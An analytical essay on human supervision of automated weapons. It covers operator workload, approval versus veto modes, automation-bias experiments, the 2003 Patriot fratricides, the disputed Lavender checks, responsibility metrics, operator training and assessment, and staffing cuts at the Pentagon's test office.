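Once the aircraft is over the valley, the commander's limits apply to every vehicle, and the operator has to look at the one on the screen. In the configuration that attacks unless somebody objects, she has 60 seconds to work out whether it is a tank, who is near it and whether to let the attack go ahead. Human factors specialists use the term supervisory control for this arrangement, in which the machine does the work while a person monitors it and steps in when necessary. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that people are very poor at it. He is an engineering psychologist who has worked on the US Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years and has grown less optimistic about automation in that time.

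### Five tasks in ninety seconds

The operator has to notice each nomination, understand what it shows, judge whether the attack should go ahead, intervene if it should not, and report what she has learned. In the earlier example, she needed 40 seconds to check the vehicle and another 40 to weigh the harm. The command and the report take 10 more seconds, for a total of 90.

| Task | Skill | Information | Time | How one can tell she did it |
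|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spotting the nomination, and anything nearby that the software has not flagged | Live video of the vehicle and its surroundings | 10 seconds | How many planted events she spots in exercises |
| Understand | Telling a tank from an excavator | Sharp video; a list of what the software confuses with armour | 30 seconds | How many planted errors she identifies |
| Judge | Weighing the target against the danger to people nearby; knowing when to ask the commander | Reach of the blast; value of the target; mission limits | 40 seconds | Her stated reasons, and whether experienced officers accept them |
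| Intervene | Using the veto, pause and recall without hesitation | Which mode the aircraft is in; state of the radio link | 5 seconds | Time from her decision to its effect |
| Report | Describing briefly what she saw and what has changed | What the commander assumed at launch | 5 seconds | Entries in the commander's log |

The times are invented, but an army could measure real ones in a simulator. An operator can do most of this well and still fail. If she recognises an excavator at once but thinks the aircraft needs her approval to attack, when it will attack unless she objects, she will do nothing and the attack will go ahead. Noticing is also harder than it seems, because she will get no alert when a tank's crew climbs out with raised hands.

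A busy operator can easily skip reporting a veto, but the commander needs to know about each one because she planned to recall the aircraft after two vetoes in the first five nominations.

### Approval, veto and a veto nobody can use

An operator who does nothing prevents an attack if the aircraft needs her approval, but allows it if the aircraft will attack unless she objects. Suppose that she is distracted during one nomination in ten, or about 2.2 of the 22. If her approval is required, the aircraft leaves those vehicles alone and misses 1.8 tanks on average. If she has only a veto, it attacks all of them, including 0.4 civilian vehicles on average, which amounts to two extra attacks on civilian vehicles in every five missions.

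Requiring approval has this advantage only if the operator withholds approval for vehicles she hasn't checked. If she approves everything to keep up, the result is the same as if the aircraft attacked immediately.

A veto can be unusable because the radio is jammed, the time to act is short, the picture is poor, or the operator's superiors have taught her that good operators don't use it. Hawley describes a long-standing American requirement for "positive human control" of automated air defences, which nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

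If the veto is unusable, the lawyer and the commander should treat the aircraft as though it attacked without waiting for a veto, and set its limits accordingly. They may accept this in some situations. Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people who tried to control each shot would be overwhelmed. Operators who trust the machine too little can also fail there. Navies that let Goalkeeper fire by itself rely on using it in open water, and a valley with farms in it doesn't offer the same protection.

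### How many nominations one person can check

Checking 22 nominations at 90 seconds each takes the operator 33 minutes of the one-hour mission. Two aircraft would produce 44 nominations, which would take 66 minutes to check, longer than the mission itself. Even if the commander had drawn the boundary to exclude the road and the village, each aircraft would still make about 18.4 nominations. Checking the nominations from two aircraft would then take 55 minutes, which fits only if they arrive at a steady rate and the operator never looks at anything else.

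Nominations rarely arrive like that, even from one aircraft. If they come at random moments, there is a 42% chance that at least one more arrives while she is checking one. By the standard formula for such queues, a nomination waits about 55 seconds on average before she starts checking it. A lorry at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 600 metres in that time, so the scene she examines may differ from the one the software assessed.

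The contract's 60 seconds would run out while the operator was still weighing the harm, so she would have to pause nearly every attack. Designers could fix this by extending the window to 90 seconds. If they shortened it to 20 seconds, she would have time only to notice the nomination and study the picture for ten seconds before the aircraft attacked, so she would have to either guess or veto everything.

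A short decision window also makes the operator's workload look light. If she has 20 seconds for each of 22 vehicles in an hour, she is occupied for little more than seven minutes, and an official who measured only how busy she was might give her a second aircraft. It is more useful to compare the time the aircraft allows for a decision with the time trained people need to make it well.

The operator also needs the remaining 27 minutes of the one-aircraft mission to look around the valley for things that the software doesn't report.

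### What people miss when software is watching too

Watching for rare events is tiring, and people get worse at it quickly. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small regular steps, and pressing a key whenever it made a double step. They missed roughly one double step in six in the first half hour, and about one in four after that. Hawley quotes an American general, Michael Vane, who described the problem for Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

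The operator of the invented aircraft has more to do than Mackworth's subjects, but wrong nominations, the events that matter most to civilians, may be as rare as the signals his subjects watched for. With the smaller search area, only about one nomination in 46 is wrong, so she could fly two missions in which every nomination is a real tank.

With automation, people may also stop looking for what they expect the machine to find. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of this with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, steering with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Across the flights, 100 events required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to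 announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the students without it. They followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

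Yet these students also did better overall, because the aid was right most of the time. For civilians, the failures may matter more than the average, so the total score may not be enough for a commander to decide whether to give operators such an aid. In the invented mission, letting through 65% of wrong nominations would lead to 2.6 attacks on civilian vehicles, compared with one if operators let through 25%.

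The students underestimated the aid, putting its reliability at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Excessive confidence in the machine therefore does not explain why they followed its mistakes. Telling operators that software makes mistakes may do little by itself, since these students already knew that.

These rates cannot be applied to soldiers, because the subjects were undergraduates earning course credit, the joystick took most of their attention, and nobody could die. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence, because both faced the same events. Adding a second person may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Training on automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not reduce the number of events they missed.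 So for the invented aircraft, it would probably be better to divide the nominations between two operators, giving each more time, than to have both watch the same screen.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot crews faced the operator's problem during the invasion of Iraq. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many other aircraft fly. Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, Hawley had worked on studies that supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

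On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the aircrew.

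The board found that the Patriot operators had followed their rules of engagement, and named eight groups of contributory factors. Three of them bear directly on supervision:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered types from all over the world instead of those that Iraq might have.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
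- Training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have turned and the software would have reclassified it.

In terms of the five tasks, the operators noticed the track and acted on it but failed to understand what it was. Most of the information that could have helped them was elsewhere.

The accounts disagree about how long the operators had to decide. The RAF board gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had handled the human side of the system, gives less than ten seconds. In a minute, the operators might have asked the neighbouring battery over the radio, but in ten seconds they could hardly have done more than accept or reject the symbol.

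After this, commanders wanted to check each target again before Patriot fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, which in effect added an approval step. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley explains that the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that in automatic mode the first ready launcher would fire. The missile searched for its target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

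The improvised step failed because the man who gave the command meant "prepare", but the command caused the machine to fire. An approval step needs a control and a command word that are used for nothing else, and everyone involved has to know which mode the weapon is in.

US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case, the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported, but found that soldiers in the F/A-18 case had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley argues that both crews did what they had been trained to do, and he thinks an Army board was wrong to recommend a reprimand for the officer. The F/A-18 finding is compatible with Hawley's argument if training had made a breach of the written procedure likely.

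Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft in that war, so 18% of the engagements were wrong, which happens to match the share in the invented mission. The cause was also similar, in that harmless objects far outnumbered targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights alongside those nine missiles. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

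### What the crews had learned to do

Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry reports, interviewing people who knew the system and observing Patriot training. The general who commissioned the work had complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and absolute trust in automation. Hawley traced both to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, and then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

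The remaining training consisted mainly of drills. Crews practised fixed procedures and counted as ready for combat once they could perform them smoothly. Hawley quotes the Army's own board of inquiry, which criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated.

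A drill can teach an operator to launch within seconds of seeing the right symbol, but it can't teach her to doubt the symbol, because in a drill it is always correct. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases in which the system is wrong or the situation is ambiguous, and to learn from experience when they can rely on it. He argues that more automation doesn't mean less training, because someone who only steps in when things go wrong needs to understand the system more deeply than someone who follows its routine.

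After 2003, the Army added oversight to firing decisions and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. But in 2006, before a test of new software, Hawley's team watched a unit complete its training events without reaching its performance targets. During the test, operators still shot at simulated friendly aircraft too often. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still reported after a 2013 assessment that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

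Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and was ignored, so he may be inclined to see the shootings as proof that he was right. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board, which had no such history with the system, reached similar conclusions about trust and training. None of them can show that a better-trained crew would have held its fire, because so many other things went wrong on the same night.

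The same caution applies to more recent shootdowns. The American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Janes reports that Navy investigations into this and three other mishaps on the same deployment identified many causes and contributing factors. A friendly-fire incident on a ship with automated defences does not by itself show that the crew trusted a machine too much.

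### Disputed checks in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried human checks concerns lists of people drawn up before an attack. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the check often consisted of confirming that the person was a man, although they knew that the software was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

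The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot determine which account is accurate without records of how long analysts spent on each name, what they consulted and how often they rejected one.

Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, and on both accounts people approved the targets. The case is relevant here because requiring approval should be safer than relying on a veto. If the officers are right, the required approval gave little more protection than an unusable veto. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final look if somebody else had already examined the evidence carefully, so the figure alone does not prove that the checking was inadequate. The officers' more serious claim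 is that nobody required them to look at the evidence.

### Measuring what the operator adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula is:

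h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Let Z be whether the aircraft attacks a vehicle, and Y whether the software nominates it. The human share is then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether a vehicle will be attacked. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the software's classification is known, which in the model can only come from the person. The share ranges from 0, when the software determines everything, to 1, when its output makes no difference.

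Suppose that the operator of the invented aircraft vetoes three of the 4 wrong nominations and none of the 18 correct ones. The aircraft then attacks 19 of the 420 vehicles:

H(Z) = h(19/420) ≈ 0.266 bits

H(Z|Y) = (22/420) × h(19/22) ≈ 0.030 bits

Resp(Z) ≈ 0.030 / 0.266 ≈ 11%

The 398 vehicles that the software does not select add nothing to the second line, because the aircraft never attacks them whatever the operator does. Even an operator who made no mistakes would have a share of only 14%.

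Yet she has prevented three of the four attacks on civilian vehicles. The measure counts her influence over all outcomes equally, although a few of them matter most, both legally and to the people in those vehicles. It also doesn't measure whether she decides well. An operator who tossed a coin for each nomination would have a share of about 30%, nearly three times the careful operator's. When Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons, they exclude this case by assuming that the operator is rational and knows how capable the machine is. Real operators may not meet that assumption. A later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), compares the model's predictions with how people behaved in experiments and how responsible they felt.

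The model is more useful for comparing designs. In the paper's example of a weapon, the software and the person both sort targets from harmless objects, and the ability of each is varied. When the software was more than twice as sensitive as the person, the human share fell below 20%. Above three times, it was close to zero, because a sensible operator would nearly always follow the machine. The share rose again if the operator and the designers weighed mistakes very differently. For example, an operator who cares much more than the designers did about hitting civilians will override even good software.

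The approval and veto versions of a weapon can get identical scores in this model because it ignores time. Douer and Meyer infer from this that the difference between them is not always as large as people think. That is true if the operator has as long as she needs. With a 20-second window, the versions differ greatly, because if she doesn't respond in time, the aircraft attacks in the veto version and waits in the approval version.

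They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, and that a person contributes significantly only if she has information the machine lacks or is better at choosing what to do. They also expect that future weapons will almost certainly be better than people at telling combatants from civilians. That prediction goes well beyond their calculations, which take the capabilities of the person and the machine as given. If the software recognizes targets by their tracks, a person with clear video and local knowledge can add a good deal in a valley where farmers use excavators, which also have tracks, however well the software performed in the tests.

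### Last safeguard or least control

The operator is the last safeguard because everyone else has done most of their work before the aircraft finds a vehicle. Only someone watching at the time can see that a tank's crew has surrendered or that a bus has stopped beside the tank. The duty to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful would have little effect if nobody were watching.

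Trabucco nevertheless thinks that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone, and the evidence from Patriot supports her. The crew that shot down the Tornado had not written the broad classification criteria, chosen the training or left the communications equipment behind. Hawley writes that reliably supervising a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

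The operator is a better safeguard against some kinds of mistake than others. The engineers can guard against misidentified excavators by retraining the software, and the commander can do so by moving the boundary. The commander can also calculate the expected errors as though the operator would veto nothing, as she did when she limited the civilian vehicles to 94. The operator's vetoes then reduce a risk that was acceptable without them, so a lapse of attention does less damage.

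Nobody can do the same for a surrender, since the software doesn't recognise one and the commander can't foresee when or where it will happen, so the operator may be the only safeguard. If a surrender is likely, the aircraft should wait for her approval and give her the full 90 seconds. It should also hold its fire whenever she falls behind, so that she still makes the decision at a busy junction, even if the force misses some tanks.

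Commanders can find out in advance how far to rely on a particular operator. In training exercises, trainers can plant wrong target nominations, as testers do, and add surrendering crews, without warning her and at the pace she would face on the mission. If she stops nine in ten of these attacks, the commander has some grounds for relying on her, but if she stops only three in ten, the commander should plan the mission as though the weapon were unsupervised.

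## Training, qualifying and staffing

When planted errors show that an operator stops only three in ten wrong attacks, her unit can train her, replace her or plan its missions without relying on her. Training is the obvious choice, but orders and contracts rarely define what a trained person must be able to do. The contract for the invented aircraft required that 9 in 10 "trained operators" be able to tell an armoured vehicle from an excavator. If fewer can, the supplier can blame their training, because the contract doesn't specify how much they need. The Geneva drafts also mention training but set no standard that an examiner could apply.

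### General knowledge, one system and its failures

General knowledge of AI includes why software fails on objects missing from its training images, and why a 1% error rate can mean that 18% of nominations are wrong. A course of a few days can teach this, and most of it stays true for years.

Knowledge of one system is narrower and goes out of date sooner. For the invented aircraft, it includes which objects the software misclassifies as armour, what each mode does if the operator does not respond, and what happens when the radio link fails. A software update can make any of this false. Puscas points out that if a system keeps learning in the field, instructors can't show operators the version they will work with.

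Practicing with failures differs from learning about them, because an operator who knows that the software mistakes excavators for tanks may still miss that error on her screen at three in the morning. The AutoPractices Project recommends that simulations include ambiguous cases and system failures, and that people rehearse what to do if an enemy jams or hacks the system.

Habits learned on one system can cause mistakes on another. Suppose an operator has spent a year on the version of the aircraft that waits for her approval and then moves to the version that attacks unless she objects. When in doubt, she may do nothing, which used to be the safe choice. Puscas calls this problem "habit transfer" and also describes studies of automated cars in which drivers crashed because they thought the car was handling more of the driving than it was.

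Instructors depend on developers for an honest list of a system's weaknesses. One expert Puscas interviewed said that engineers tend to show where a system works best and find it hard to be open about where it doesn't. Instructors therefore also need the independent testers' results.

### What each role has to demonstrate

A training plan can state what each person must be able to do, how an examiner will check it and when the qualification runs out. The plan below is for the invented aircraft. Research has not established firm renewal periods for these roles, so the suggested ones are based on how quickly each kind of knowledge goes out of date.

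| Role | What the person must demonstrate | Exercise | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Explains where the aircraft is likely to be wrong; sets limits that keep errors below a given share; refuses missions that can't meet them | Plans three missions from written files, one with an outdated vehicle count and one with no acceptable limits | Every year, and before a move to new terrain |
| Operator | Stops wrong attacks without blocking too many right ones; notices what the software doesn't flag | Flies simulated missions with planted errors | Every three months, after relevant updates and after a month without practice |
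| Legal adviser | Asks for the evidence that a decision depends on; writes conditions that people can observe | Reviews a test file with a hidden flaw, then advises on a mission where tank crews may surrender | Every two years, and when the weapon or the law changes |
| Tester | Chooses a sample that matches the intended use; states what the results can't support | Designs a trial for software with a fault that a careless sample would miss | Every two years, and for each new type of software |
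| Procurement officer | Writes terms that testers can check; secures access to data | Watches an operator at work, then finds the gaps in a draft contract | Before each major purchase |

All five need the general knowledge. The lawyer and the procurement officer need less detail about the aircraft than the operator does, but they still have to practise with failures, in their case flawed files and contracts.

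The commander's exercise should include a mission she ought to refuse. If every exercise ends in a launch, she may learn that her superiors expect her to launch, much as Patriot crews learned from drills to trust their screens.

Examiners should come from outside the unit, because a commander who reports how many of his operators are ready has a reason to want them to pass.

### A sample assessment for operators

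The operator's assessment could consist of five one-hour simulated missions with the version of the aircraft that attacks unless she objects. The software nominates 20 vehicles per mission, or 100 in all. Of these, 80 are tanks that she should let the aircraft attack. The trainers have planted the other 20, which she should stop it from attacking: 10 civilian lorries, 5 excavators and 5 tanks whose crews are surrendering. She doesn't know how many vehicles they have planted or when these will appear.

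| | She lets the attack go ahead | She stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is lawful and within the commander's limits | Correct acceptance | Wrong refusal |
| The attack is unlawful or outside the limits | Wrong acceptance | Correct refusal |

If she doesn't respond in time, the trainers record an acceptance, because the aircraft would attack. They would record a refusal for the version that waits for approval.

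If the army sets the pass mark at 80 correct decisions out of 100, all three operators in the next table pass. The last two columns apply their error rates to the original mission, in which the software nominates 18 armoured and 4 civilian vehicles.

| Operator | Wrong acceptances (of 20) | Wrong refusals (of 80) | Correct decisions | Civilian vehicles attacked per mission | Armoured vehicles attacked per mission |
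|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 80 | 4 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 80 | 2 | 15.8 |
| C | 2 | 18 | 80 | 0.4 | 14 |

Operator A never used the veto and could have got the same result without paying attention. The pass rate doesn't show this because most nominations are correct, so an operator who accepts all of them is usually right.

The army therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of mistake, such as no more than 2 wrong acceptances and 12 wrong refusals. All three operators would fail, though C would fail only for too many wrong refusals. An operator at both limits would allow 0.4 attacks on civilian vehicles per mission and miss 2.7 of the 18 tanks. Officials should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, as they did for the software's settings.

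An operator can stay within two separate error limits and still have a weakness. One who stops every lorry and excavator but misses two of the five surrenders would pass with 2 wrong acceptances in 20, even though nobody else is in a position to catch the surrenders she misses. Examiners should therefore report the results for each type of error.

Twenty planted errors are also too few to prove much. If an operator stops all 20, her true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation testers use for trials with no failures. For the five surrenders alone, it could be as high as 45%. If she takes the test four times a year and stops all 80 planted errors, the upper bound falls to about 4%. Her unit should keep every result, including failed attempts, because an operator who lets through one wrong nomination in four has a 9% chance of staying within the limit of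 two on one attempt, but a 25% chance of doing so at least once in three.

The test may also make operators more alert than they are in the field, because one in five of its nominations is wrong, compared with one in 46 when the commander has excluded the road and the village. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more overreliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. At the realistic error rate, trainers would need about 50 missions to present 20 errors. They could spread these missions through a year of ordinary exercises without telling operators which ones count.

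All of these errors begin when the software nominates a target. Trainers should also include some events that the software doesn't flag, such as a line of refugees walking into the valley, and score those events separately.

### What training achieves

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI, based on quiz questions, programming experience, use of AI products and how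 much the person had heard about AI.

People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If soldiers follow the same pattern as they learn, a one-day introduction to AI could make them rely on the software more.

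The experiment can't show whether they would, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. It also has little data on the highest scorers, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training can still make it less common. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not completely. Training also had only a partial effect in the experiment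 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

Keeping watch for long periods is even harder to train. Puscas writes that selection helps because some people are better at it than others, but that errors become more frequent the longer people keep watch, even when they are well chosen and well trained. Shorter shifts may therefore help operators more than further training in staying alert.

In the newest test, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer.

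| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Across the whole experiment, the cadets also switched more often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). The young civilians barely distinguished between the two, which suggests that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

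Kahn and colleagues take the last row of the table as evidence that both groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice, but the row may measure something else. They describe it as a count of rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. Its total for the cadets is 516, though, and there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. If the row includes all of those rounds, a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and had no reason to switch, is counted as refusing good advice.

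The results also do not prove that West Point's teaching made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, little better than guessing. The estimates in the second row allow for this, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets expect to use such systems in their careers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The experiment also did not test whether the cadets would notice something the AI had failed to report.

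These studies support spending most of the training time for the hypothetical aircraft on its failures and only a little on AI in general. They don't give commanders reason to assume that a trained operator will catch every error.

### How reliable machines erode skill

An operator can lose her skill after she qualifies, because she gets little practice when the machine works well. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, and people used to learn and maintain that skill by doing the routine work.

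Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated system have usually done the same job by hand. The first operators of the invented aircraft might be former scouts who spent years identifying vehicles through binoculars. Ten years later, their successors may have looked only at vehicles that the software had already marked as armoured.

Better software gives operators less real practice at catching errors. Suppose that an operator flies 100 missions a year over an area with 40 civilian vehicles. With an error rate of 1%, she sees about 40 wrong nominations a year. If engineers reduce the rate to 0.1%, she sees about 4, and civilians are much safer overall. But she then meets a real error only about once every three months, so nearly all her practice has to come from exercises. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to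 intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

Some skills last longer without practice than others. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If weapon operators are similar, their judgement about when to veto an attack will decline long before their ability to operate the veto button.

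To maintain their skills, operators could spend an hour a week identifying vehicles in video without the software's suggestions, then compare their answers with the software's. The AutoPractices Project recommends continuous practice in questioning a system's outputs, partly to prevent loss of skill. It also suggests that testers check whether an interface is likely to weaken its users' abilities.

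Commanders and lawyers can lose skills in the same way. If a planning program always proposes the search area, a commander may forget how to work out how many civilian vehicles the area can safely contain.

### Courses, engineers and contractors

Some armed forces already teach their members about AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, all West Point cadets learn to work with AI tools, whatever they study. The academy devoted the 2024–25 academic year to the theme "The Human and the Machine". The US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center works with Carnegie Mellon University to train a smaller number of soldiers in more technical skills.

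West Point teaches mostly general knowledge, and its students will be lieutenants before they command anything large. It can't qualify them on a weapon they may first use years later. Also, many of the people who supervise weapons are not officers. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

Testers and engineers are harder to recruit because technology companies want the same people and can usually pay them more. In December 2025 the US government launched Tech Force, a programme to attract software engineers. Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions* reports that the defence department is also recruiting engineers through an initiative called War Force.

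The same department lost about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects, according to Lyskawa's *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (2026). *Civilian Workforce* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 22 of the department's 40 components had planned civilian reductions for at least one year between 2023 and 2025. These totals don't show how many testers or software engineers left. But even a talented new engineer needs time to learn how a particular weapon fails, and the person who knew may have left.

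Governments often fill such gaps with contractors, including the supplier's own instructors. The armed forces can limit the conflict of interest by having the supplier teach the controls and someone else write the planted errors and mark the assessments.

Smaller states have an additional problem, because much of the work doesn't shrink with the force. An operator who takes the five-hour assessment four times a year needs 20 hours in a simulator. That comes to 6,000 hours a year for an army with 300 operators and 120 for a country with six. But both need someone to write new scenarios, a tester who can recognise an unrepresentative sample and a lawyer who can read a test file, so the small country needs many more support staff per operator.

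The AutoPractices Project encourages states to work together on benchmarks and share lessons. Neighbouring countries could share a team of examiners and a set of scenarios, to which each could add its own farm machinery and terrain. They might hesitate, though, to let others see how often their operators fail. A country that can't fill these roles even with help could buy a system that only suggests targets, or use its weapon only on the open sea.

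### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The US Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) was an unusually strong source of independent expertise. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to judge whether new systems work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut most of its civilian posts.

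Accounts of the cut differ because some are based on authorised posts and others on people employed. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. An official told DefenseScoop that the office employed 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. Hegseth's memo allowed for 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The office therefore lost 76% of its authorised civilian posts and about half of its actual staff.

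Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office did redundant work that the law did not require, and he estimated in a memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The individual services still run their own tests. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) said the change might weaken the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

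GAO reported on the results on 30 June 2026. Military Times describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025, but Hegseth's memo had planned for 45, so the office may just have reached its new size. The number of weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed tests or cancellation. Even so, each member of staff now has about 3.8 programmes on average, up from 2.8.

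That comparison leaves out the contractors, whose support Hegseth ended within seven days. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the department's raw test data, which the office needed every day. GAO (2026) found that stopping its contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise and mentioned gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Those gaps matter for any weapon whose operator needs a radio link to stop it. The office also lost all but one of its senior civilian executives. According to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which quotes GAO's report, such executives had put the testers "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Without that standing, testers may find it harder to tell those leaders that a weapon isn't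 ready.

GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times notes, however, that GAO did not identify a weapon in service with a fault that the office had missed. The published totals also don't show how many of the programmes that left the list were for autonomous weapons.

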